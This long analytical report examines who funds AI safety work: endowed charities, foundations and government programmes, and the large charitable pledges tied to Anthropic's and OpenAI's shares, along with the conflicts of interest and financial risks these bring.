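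An endowed charity is free to take unpopular positions, but the same freedom lets it persist with a bad strategy. It has to persuade only its own board that its work is going well, whereas a charity that has to raise its budget each year must also persuade a donor, even if that donor's judgement is poor.

The Future of Life Institute's board has five members, including Tallinn, who is also a donor. In 2025 the institute paid one board member $333,185 in consulting fees and another $470,826 in salary. These payments leave few members of such a small board without a financial interest, though many charities have a paid executive on the board. The president and treasurer of the Lightcone Foundation, which holds much of the money, belong to the same family, according to its 2022 tax filing on Siviq.

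Outsiders can still criticise the institute. In January 2023 it had to explain publicly why it had considered and rejected a grant proposal from a foundation linked to *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper that critics describe as far-right. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered questions on an internet forum about his brother, who had published articles in the newspaper without pay. The institute's critics had no grant to withhold if they found the explanation unsatisfactory.

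The institute does accept some checks. It publishes audited accounts, has a conflict-of-interest policy and reports its funding in the EU's lobbying register. Regulators can act if it breaks the law, but not if its campaigns are merely ineffective. Buterin gave up the power to intervene on those grounds when he made his gift unconditional.

A donor who wants to preserve independence without giving one board permanent control can require the board to spend the money by a set date, or release the gift in stages after outside reviews. A review every five years would spare the staff annual fundraising. But it would bring back some of the donor's influence, because staff would have a reason to avoid work the reviewers might dislike.

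## Foundations and governments from outside the community

Many AI safety donors came to the field through effective altruism, the rationality community or friends in one of them. Foundations outside these communities have much more money, and governments have bigger budgets still. The Ford Foundation reports a $16 billion endowment in *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. If it pays out the legal minimum of roughly 5 percent, it gives away about $800 million a year, which is more than the top of Open Philanthropy's estimated range for all AI safety and security philanthropy in 2024.

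Several obstacles may explain why so little of this money reaches the field. Foundations may doubt that they could find good grants, or may not understand the field's vocabulary. They may care more about the harm AI does today, fear a political fight, or want to avoid any association with effective altruism. But some outside funders have given since 2023, and the work they chose to fund gives some idea of which obstacles matter.

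### Money for academic research

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The agency sought ways to make machine-learning systems behave safely, and evidence that the methods work. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shared the cost. In October 2023 the agency announced awards worth $10.9 million.

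The agency ran the competition, so people outside Good Ventures guided how part of its money was spent. The programme could also reach professors who regularly apply to federal agencies but might never have approached a foundation in San Francisco. But it could not protect the field against losing Good Ventures' support, because Good Ventures was funding part of the programme.

Schmidt Sciences brought its own money to AI safety. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, founded the non-profit in 2024 to support research in fields from astrophysics to climate. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), it named 27 projects that would share $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. The projects develop technical methods for testing large language models, to make them less harmful, less error-prone and harder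 to misuse. The grantees include researchers with very different views of AI's future, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about losing control of it, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that attacks exaggerated claims about the technology.

The 2026 call was closer to catastrophic risk. Schmidt Sciences asked for research that would:

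- explain and predict why models still learn goals their makers didn't intend;
- find measurements and remedies that change what a model learns as well as what it says;
- oversee systems whose work people can no longer check directly, and manage the risks when many AI systems interact.

Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger proposals. A separate pilot programme, advertised as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. The total for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants for 2026 is about $20 million, according to one outside estimate.

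Staff and outside reviewers assess the proposals. Applicants must plausibly argue that their work would reduce risks from the most advanced systems. Schmidt Sciences warned that applicants with weak proposals often offer a new test without showing that it measures anything important, or promise to "explore" a subject without naming an experiment.

Even so, some of its grants are only loosely connected to preventing catastrophe. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning (arguing towards a conclusion one already favours) in language models, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Her results might help engineers notice when a model's stated reasons are unreliable, or they might mainly make chatbots fairer.

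### An industry fund that lost its outside manager

AI companies have also paid for safety research outside their own laboratories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in late 2023 they helped start the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed.

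The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first. This put an outside organisation between the companies and researchers who might find faults in their products. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund.

The Forum then announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most of the projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* relate closely to catastrophic risk. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's outward behaviour, without access to the model's internals. SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The California Institute of Technology is working on ways to use AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins. The University of Illinois and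 Morgan State University are both studying AI and cyberattacks.

The grants also gave Apollo and FAR.AI, another recipient, a source of income besides Open Philanthropy, which had funded both.

The change of manager made a conflict of interest harder to avoid. A researcher who finds that a company's model gives useful advice on making a virus may soften her report if that company belongs to the body that will judge her next application. This problem existed from the start because the companies supplied the money, but Meridian had provided some distance between them and the researchers. The fund may also be short-lived. The latest grants used about half of its original money, an earlier group of grantees had already received some of the rest, and the Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow, urgent research projects.

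### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has put together a larger research fund with a longer list of partners. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million, about $36 million, by February 2026. Its backers fall into three groups:

- public bodies, including UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes;
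- companies, namely Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. When the institute announced the new total, it did not publish what the other partners gave, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is public.

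The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff checked each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team strength, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, about 7 percent of applications. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

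Three projects described in UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checking component's training is meant to minimise its tendency to pursue goals of its own.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep a capable AI system under control, and when it would be safer for the system to forget what it has learned.
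- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict and steer.

This programme matches the AI safety community's concerns more closely than the other outside programmes do. It also brings in senior academics from economics and physics, who might not have applied to a specialist AI safety funder.

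OpenAI's reason for joining is evidence of what outside donors want. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company explained that the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and that OpenAI's money would fund more of them without influencing which were chosen. A company or foundation with no grantmakers could join on the same terms and add money to the field without needing staff who can judge alignment research.

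The Alignment Project has been better at attracting funders from several countries than at finding new experts to advise it. According to Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, the project's advisory board includes Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Both men had already received grants from Schmidt Sciences. Kolter is also on the board of OpenAI, another backer, and Bengio's organization LawZero won one of the project's grants. The advisory board guides strategy and a different board assessed the proposals, so neither man necessarily made decisions that affected him directly.

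### Humanity AI: half a billion dollars for other priorities

The largest pledge in this group, from the Humanity AI coalition, has very little to do with catastrophic risk. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, launched the coalition in October 2025. It describes itself as a $500 million initiative over five years (Humanity AI, 2026).

Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Security is the closest to AI safety in name, though the MacArthur Foundation's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. The Omidyar Network mentions risks in critical sectors such as energy, which are a little closer to AI safety.

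On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced more than $18 million in grants from a pooled fund, but it had chosen recipients for only $8 million of this. Ten organisations received $500,000 each:

| Recipients | Purpose of the grants |
|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, TechEquity | Making AI companies and governments accountable for effects on workers, the climate and the wider economy |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Civil rights, and redress for digital harms |
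| Distributed AI Research Institute | Research led by affected communities |
| Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI | Policy analysis, and cooperation between companies, academics and campaigners |
| Pulitzer Center | Training and support for journalists |
| Kinfolk Tech | Art and technology about collective memory |
| Student Defense | Guidance for universities that adopt AI |

The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The two policy groups are probably closest to the concerns of AI safety funders, but neither grant is specifically for preventing a catastrophe.

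The remaining $10 million is for a public competition that opened in September 2026. It offers $75,000 to $1 million to American projects on education, work or culture, which leaves out even the coalition's own security priority. Affected communities must lead the work, and Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* excludes projects that are mainly research. Under these rules, a laboratory that tests whether AI models could help make biological weapons would have almost no chance of funding.

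The leaders of these foundations are worried about who controls AI. In Mark Sullivan's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (Fast Company Middle East), Michele Jawando, president of the Omidyar Network, said that one or two people were deciding how society should use AI. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, said in the same article that his foundation's entire $9 billion would not come close to what companies and investors were spending. Some AI safety funders are also concerned about concentrated power. Longview, for example, asked for proposals on the subject in 2026. A foundation that already supports work on corporate accountability may find projects on concentrated power easier to fund than research on AI that escapes human control.

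### Which obstacles matter most?

Foundations explain what they fund more readily than what they turn down, so most of the evidence about their reluctance is indirect.

#### Doubts about finding good grants

AI safety has no lack of applicants, although donors often gave Alexander Berger such a lack as their reason for holding back. The Alignment Project rejected more than nine tenths of its applications, and the AI Safety Fund rejected almost as large a share. For a foundation without specialists, the harder problem is telling good proposals from bad ones. It can hire reviewers, as Schmidt Sciences did, or pay into a programme that already has them.

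Both solutions work best for academic research, where expert review is long established and a foundation can ask professors to read proposals. They are much less useful when an unknown founder wants to start a think tank, because her proposal may depend on her political judgement and contacts, and no established group of reviewers exists to assess those.

#### Unfamiliar vocabulary

Some funders have changed their terminology while keeping most of the subject matter. Schmidt Sciences called its programme "AI Safety Science" in 2025 and "Science of Trustworthy AI" in 2026, though the 2026 call dealt more directly with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. When ministers announced the new partners, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology defined alignment as making sure AI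 acts as intended, and linked it to public trust and shorter waits for medical scans.

Neither funder said it chose these words to win over donors. Plainer language probably helps, but it can also hide a disagreement. Two donors who support "AI security" would fund very different groups if one wanted to protect people from unfair lending software and the other wanted to stop a terrorist from using a chatbot to design a virus.

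#### Present harms and future risks

This looks like the most serious obstacle for large foundations. The members of Humanity AI had money, experienced staff and a strong interest in AI, but still chose other work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) presented the launch in the context of fake videos, AI's electricity use, children who turn to chatbots for company, and young workers who may lose their jobs.

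Better grant proposals won't settle this disagreement, which is partly about facts and partly about purpose. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing most people within 20 years will find it hard to put school guidelines first, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can reasonably prefer to help workers who are losing their jobs now. Foundations also have different purposes, and a foundation for the arts may leave even a serious risk to others.

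The two sides can still agree on particular policies. Independent audits could catch both biased hiring systems and models with dangerous abilities, and liability laws could make companies pay for either kind of harm. A think tank working on such policies is more likely than a laboratory studying alignment theory to win support from a foundation like Ford.

#### Political exposure

Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project all pay for technical research. Funding such research rarely means taking sides in a dispute between legislators and companies. This is only weak evidence that outside funders avoid political risk, because each programme exists to fund research.

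Humanity AI's members openly support groups that want to hold the technology industry accountable, so they can't be afraid of politics in general. They may instead be reluctant to join a fight whose aims they didn't choose.

British ministers promote AI as a way to improve public services and create jobs, and they welcomed OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, so they seem unlikely to pay for a campaign to pause AI development. A new government could also cut the research programme.

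#### Association with effective altruism

Effective altruism's reputation suffered after FTX collapsed, and some people Humanity AI supports were already hostile to the movement. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has publicly accused it of promoting a dangerous form of AI safety.

Yet several outside funders have worked with people from the community. The Packard Foundation, which also belongs to Humanity AI, put money into the AI Safety Fund alongside Tallinn. The British government accepted a contribution from Zhang's fund. Schmidt Sciences looked for applicants on LessWrong with a post titled *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*. In all three cases, an organisation from outside the community managed the programme, which may have made cooperation easier.

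These examples include only funders who took part. A foundation that stayed away because of effective altruism's reputation would probably have done so quietly, so the reputation may be a larger obstacle than public records show.

### New money or redirected grants?

A grant can be new to AI safety without adding anything to philanthropy as a whole. If Schmidt Sciences spent $1 million less on astronomy and $1 million more on testing AI models, AI safety would have gained $1 million all the same. Judged in this way, the programmes differ a good deal:

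| Programme | Amount | New to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $20 million | Partly, since Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shared the cost |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | Probably almost all |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Mostly, though Tallinn was already a major donor |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Probably mostly, though Zhang's fund and others already gave to the field |
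| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Very little of it goes to AI safety |

The amounts also overlap, because Schmidt Sciences paid for its own programme and contributed to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Companies' contributions may have replaced some research grants that they would otherwise have made directly.

It is unclear how much of Humanity AI's pledge is new money, even for AI work in general. The MacArthur Foundation describes the pledge as more than $500 million in new investments, but only some of the money passes through the pooled fund, and members make many of the grants themselves from their existing programmes. Suppose a foundation already gives $2 million a year to a workers' rights group, and the group starts a project on automated hiring. If the foundation now counts the $2 million towards its pledge, Humanity AI's total rises but the group has no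 more money than before. The coalition doesn't appear to have published what its members were spending on AI before it began, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

Schmidt Sciences' 2025 grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project total about $56 million before subtracting the overlap between them. Good Ventures' commitments for 2026 alone were on course to exceed $1 billion, about 18 times as much.

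Much of this money also can't replace what a grantee would lose if Good Ventures stopped funding it. These programmes mostly fund particular research projects, but organisations also need to pay for rent, accounting and staff salaries between projects. Schmidt Sciences limits such indirect costs to 10 percent. If that means 10 percent of direct research costs, a study with $500,000 in direct costs can bring in at most $50,000 towards running the organisation. The conservative think tanks, online forum and school outreach programmes on Todd's list of groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding would find few places to apply, because most of their work isn't technical research.

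## Anthropic and OpenAI: wealth from the companies themselves

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have created fortunes thousands of times larger than any of these research programmes, and many of the people who hold them already worry about AI. The largest new source of money is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

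Anthropic's shares could reach charities in three ways. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company adds more shares when they give. Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares for the Public Benefit Fund. Different people control these three groups of shares, and some of the promises are much firmer than others, but news reports often add the three together.

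### The founders' pledge

The founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at the issue price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company's share register roughly confirms this. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.70 billion in all. At $83 a share, these holdings are worth $141 billion, and the pledged 80 percent is worth $113 billion.

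Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge doesn't bind them and that its value depends on the share price. When Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value tripled in nine months although no one pledged more shares, and it could fall just as easily.

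Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expected people who made their money in AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they see great danger and great promise in the technology.

### Employees' pledges and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). When employees give shares to a charity of their choice, Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by people whose job offers came on or after 17 May 2024.

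Anthropic has not said how much its employees have pledged in total, but it has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch used this reserve to estimate the pledges, as UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports. The estimate works out if 84 percent of the reserved shares are for 3-to-1 matches and 16 percent for 1-to-1 matches:

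1. The 3-to-1 matches use 462 million shares (84 percent of 550 million), so employees must have pledged a third as many, or 154 million.
2. The 1-to-1 matches use the other 88 million shares, so employees must have pledged 88 million.
3. Employees have therefore pledged about 242 million shares. At $95 each, a price from the first days of trading, these are worth $23 billion.
4. At the same price, the company's 550 million shares are worth about $52 billion. (TechCrunch's figure is $53 billion, because the reserve is slightly larger than 550 million.)

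The number of shares employees pledged depends on the split between the two match rates. For the same company contribution, employees would have pledged 183 million shares if every match were 3-to-1 and 550 million if every match were 1-to-1.

Anthropic's filing shows that some of this money has already been donated, although Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, wrote that none had. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched them with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Depending on the mix of matching rates, employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, so charities received roughly $2.7 billion to $4 billion in stock before the company went public. Much of it may be in donor-advised funds.

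Pledging also gives employees some power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a public share sale in the United States, describes a special class of employee shares with votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This rewards employees for pledging, regardless of which charities they choose or how soon those charities can spend the money.

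### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, subject to shareholders' approval. The fund would hold 5 percent of the company, or about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the issue price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The first threshold is a share price of about $124.50. If the board then added the full 2 percent, the fund would hold about 7 percent of the company, worth some $148 billion, more than double its initial value.

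The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary American foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or use its assets for charity unless Anthropic accepts those duties. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

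Because Anthropic owns the fund, control of its money lies with the people who control Anthropic:

- The founders together hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. It had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the trustees choose their own successors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.
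- The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, on Mowshowitz's reading.

The fund's shares carry no votes, so the founders can't use them to increase their control of the company. But a think tank that accepts a grant from the fund is accepting Anthropic's money, and it would be hard to present the fund as an outside supporter in a debate about how governments should regulate Anthropic.

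The fund may also do little for AI safety. Anthropic says it keeps most of its safety research inside the company, where the work also has commercial value, and its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. UA.News describes this as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic's announcement presents it as a company commitment made before the fund existed.

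### How much will go to AI safety?

No source gives an estimate of the share of any of the three streams that will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, but many of those groups work on poverty or animal welfare. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

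Even a small share would matter. Suppose that the employees' pledges and the match are worth $66 billion, their value at the issue price, and that charities receive the money evenly over ten years:

| Share for AI safety | Per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | $66 million |
| 5 percent | $330 million |
| 20 percent | $1.3 billion |

If Anthropic's employees gave 1 percent, the total would be nearly twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. If they gave 20 percent, it would exceed the $1 billion that Good Ventures was on course to commit to AI safety in 2026. The field could gain a useful extra donor or a new dominant one, and the founders' much larger pledge widens the range further.

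### What could delay or shrink the money

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Companies usually impose such a lock-up when they go public, to keep insiders from flooding the market with shares. Gifts of these shares would come too late for a research group that needs to pay salaries in January.

Donor-advised funds may cause a much longer delay. An engineer who moves $4 million in shares to one in April 2027 would receive Anthropic's match, but might then spend two years deciding what to support. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, expects young AI workers to give quickly because they already see the technology's effects. He sells the accounts, so he isn't neutral, but he may be right about people who think the next few years will be decisive.

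The share price could also fall before the charities sell. Anthropic closed its first day at $97.17 and its second at $88.91, after dropping close to the issue price during trading. The table shows how much the three streams would be worth at different prices, in billions of dollars:

| Stream | $41.50 | $83 | $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 56 | 113 | 129 |
| Employees' pledges and match | 33 | 66 | 75 |
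| Public Benefit Fund | 35 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 125 | 249 | 285 |

(Rounding makes some columns differ slightly from their totals.)

TechCrunch's widely repeated total of about $156 billion leaves out the founders.

Selling so many shares could lower the price, as the Future of Life Institute's sale of Buterin's tokens probably did. Anthropic sold roughly 1.1 billion shares in the public offering. Employees and the company have promised almost 800 million shares to charity, and the founders another 1.36 billion. The market for Anthropic's shares can absorb far more selling than the market for a memecoin could, but charities that all sell within the same few months may still get less than they expected.

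An employee who pledged half her shares when they were worth $200,000 may also change her mind once they are worth $5 million, or after she has children, leaves the company or loses faith in its mission. TechCrunch noted that its estimate depends on employees keeping their pledges.

Clawbacks like those that followed FTX's collapse are a smaller worry. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so charities could keep what they had received even if the AI industry collapsed. They would still lose whatever donors had promised but not yet given.

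### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a company under it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about a quarter of the company's shares. In the spring of 2026 the foundation held 25.8 percent, worth about $220 billion at a company valuation of roughly $850 billion. That is about three times the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at the issue price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the two companies' stock market listings will create the world's largest charitable organisations.

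The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience". AI resilience means preparing for the harm AI could do, and includes model safety, defences against biological threats and AI's effects on children. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its life sciences work.

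The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants had little to do with catastrophic risk. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups, many of which help people learn about AI or find work. An outside digest of funders estimates that the foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That would be only about 0.1 percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI, but it would already make the foundation one of the largest funders in the field. The estimate may include work on children or pandemics that other funders would not count as AI safety.

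The OpenAI Foundation has the legal power to appoint the company's directors, so it formally supervises the company. But when OpenAI restructured, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director may approve a grant to a group that tests OpenAI's models or campaigns for limits on them, then have to consider that group's findings when the company's board discusses its next product. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success, and its stake is too large to exchange easily for other investments.

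### Can company wealth pay for criticism of the company?

Critics expect donors from AI companies to favour technical research over campaigns to restrain the industry. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that little of the money would reach PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more advanced AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics also fear an indirect effect. If only research jobs multiply, people entering the field will take those jobs to earn a living, leaving fewer people to campaign even if no existing group loses funding.

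The evidence for deliberate bias is thin so far. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", but she was criticising a different funder, and one that had turned her down. Employees may also prefer research for sincere reasons. People who believe nobody should build such systems are unlikely to take jobs building them, so a company's staff will lean towards the view that research can make AI safe. Selling their shares would remove their financial interest but wouldn't change this belief.

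The matching programme also favours charities over lobbying groups, whatever donors believe. Groups that want to lobby without the limits on charities usually register as 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations. Suppose an employee has $100,000 in shares and qualifies for a 3-to-1 match. If she gives the shares to a charity, it receives $400,000. If she sells them and gives the money to a 501(c)(4), it receives at most $100,000, and less after tax. To choose the 501(c)(4), she would have to think its lobbying at least four times as valuable per dollar. The Public Benefit Fund has ruled out lobbying altogether.

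Other people think these employees could be unusually good donors. They know which safety problems are hard, which results are convincing and which researchers are able, so they may need less help than a retired executive would. They also disagree with one another. If half of the company's 5,300 staff take part in the matching programme, roughly 2,600 people can each choose their own charities. A senior researcher who has seen her employer cut corners may be better placed than any outsider to fund a group that would detect such lapses.

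Anthropic employees' views may be less uniform than their links to effective altruism suggest. Nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined but still a tiny part of the staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has signed a public pledge to give at least 10 percent of his income to effective charities, yet he and his sister Daniela, the president, have distanced themselves from the movement. Nobody appears to have surveyed the rest of the staff about where they plan to give, so it is unclear how varied their grants will be.

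#### Paying the reviewers

The conflict is sharpest for organisations that check the companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that major AI developers have independent bodies review their claims, and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might review them. Karnofsky himself has several connections to the field's funding, as he co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

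If a testing group got $6 million of its $10 million budget from 40 Anthropic employees but owned no Anthropic shares, it could pass a narrow test of financial interest. But if it published a report that halved the share price, its donors would lose half the wealth they give from, and some might feel it had attacked their colleagues. The group's director could weigh these consequences before publishing even if nobody threatened the group.

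A reviewer could limit the problem by counting everyone who works at one company as a single funder and capping that funder's share of the reviewer's budget. Some organisations in the field already limit how much they take from Good Ventures. Donors could also sell their shares before giving, though they would then pay more tax and lose the match.

Longview's ban on gifts from AI companies' founders and board members goes further. Such a rule makes sense for a group whose value depends on people trusting its independence. But it rules out a great deal of money, because the founders have pledged more than either the match or the fund is worth at the issue price. A laboratory that studies how neural networks work needs the rule much less, since other researchers can check its results regardless of who paid for them.

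### Several donors, one share price

Three of the field's older funders, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. None of them seems to have published the current value of their stake.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. This addresses one conflict of interest, since the couple will not gain from the stake if Anthropic's value rises, but the non-profit will still have less to give if the price falls.

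Two foundations outside the community, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, have also invested directly in Anthropic, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Rey Ramsey, who leads the Cummings foundation, called the investment "the ultimate learning opportunity". The danger to these foundations is smaller because foundations of this kind rarely buy shares in single companies, and a large endowment can survive the loss of one investment.

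Suppose three donors have $1 billion each, with 90, 50 and 10 percent of it in Anthropic shares, and each gives away 5 percent of their wealth every year. If the share price falls by 70 percent, they lose 63, 35 and 7 percent of their wealth, and their combined giving drops from $150 million a year to about $98 million. A charity that raised a third of its budget from each donor would face cuts from all three at once.

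Adding OpenAI's money would diversify funding less than it seems to, because the prices of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic shares probably all depend on how much people expect to earn from AI. Anthropic's shares fell on their second day of trading as investors sold shares in AI companies in general. A donor whose money comes from farmland or supermarkets would protect the field better than another AI millionaire who gives the same amount. Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early and holding safer investments until they make their grants, though they will miss further gains if the price keeps rising.

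Owning shares in the same industry also affects funders' judgement. A strict new law could lower the value of every AI company and so reduce what several funders can give, which gives them a shared financial reason to oppose a law they might otherwise disagree about. Tallinn is a shareholder and has still used his grants to promote legal limits on AI, but a charity can't count on other shareholders to do the same.

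### Preparing for the new donors

Estimates of the total philanthropic money have encouraged many organisations to prepare for it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. She also estimated that donors intend to give an extra $37 billion or more a year, which implies an annual payout of about a tenth of the assets, twice the legal minimum for a private foundation. This giving would be spread across all causes, not only AI safety.

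Kaufman concluded that existing donors should give sooner if the charities they support will have plenty of money in two years, because a dollar does more good now than it will then. This is sound as long as the new donors turn up and like the same charities. A supporter of PauseAI would have reason to save some of her money instead, because the group may be just as short of funds in 2028.

Many of the new donors will probably go to established advisers first. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the money. Alexander Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". If the founders mostly follow Coefficient Giving's advice, AI safety will gain rich new donors, but their grants will reflect the judgements of the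 same staff, who are already short of time.

Transformer names Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as alternative advisers that could help people give large sums to AI safety. Counterfactual Capital is a newer effort to prepare for these donors, and several people in the field have been planning services to help individuals make small, fast grants without relying on the usual funders' opinions. Such services have to earn donors' trust before spring 2027 to reach them before the donors choose an adviser or leave their shares in a donor-advised fund.

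Charities are also preparing, with some restraint. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his relationships with advisers may matter more. He has tried to be "gentle and slow" because newly rich people will be getting calls from everyone who has their number. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised groups to expect more attention from journalists and to invest early in honest conduct.

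For groups expecting these donations, the hardest decision is when to hire. Anthropic is more financially secure than FTX was, with a real product and large revenues, but groups can't pay salaries with pledges. A group that expects $2 million from an Anthropic employee in 2027 could plan the work now, ask an existing funder to cover the first few months, and sign contracts only after the employee has transferred the shares.

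## How dependent the field and its organisations remain

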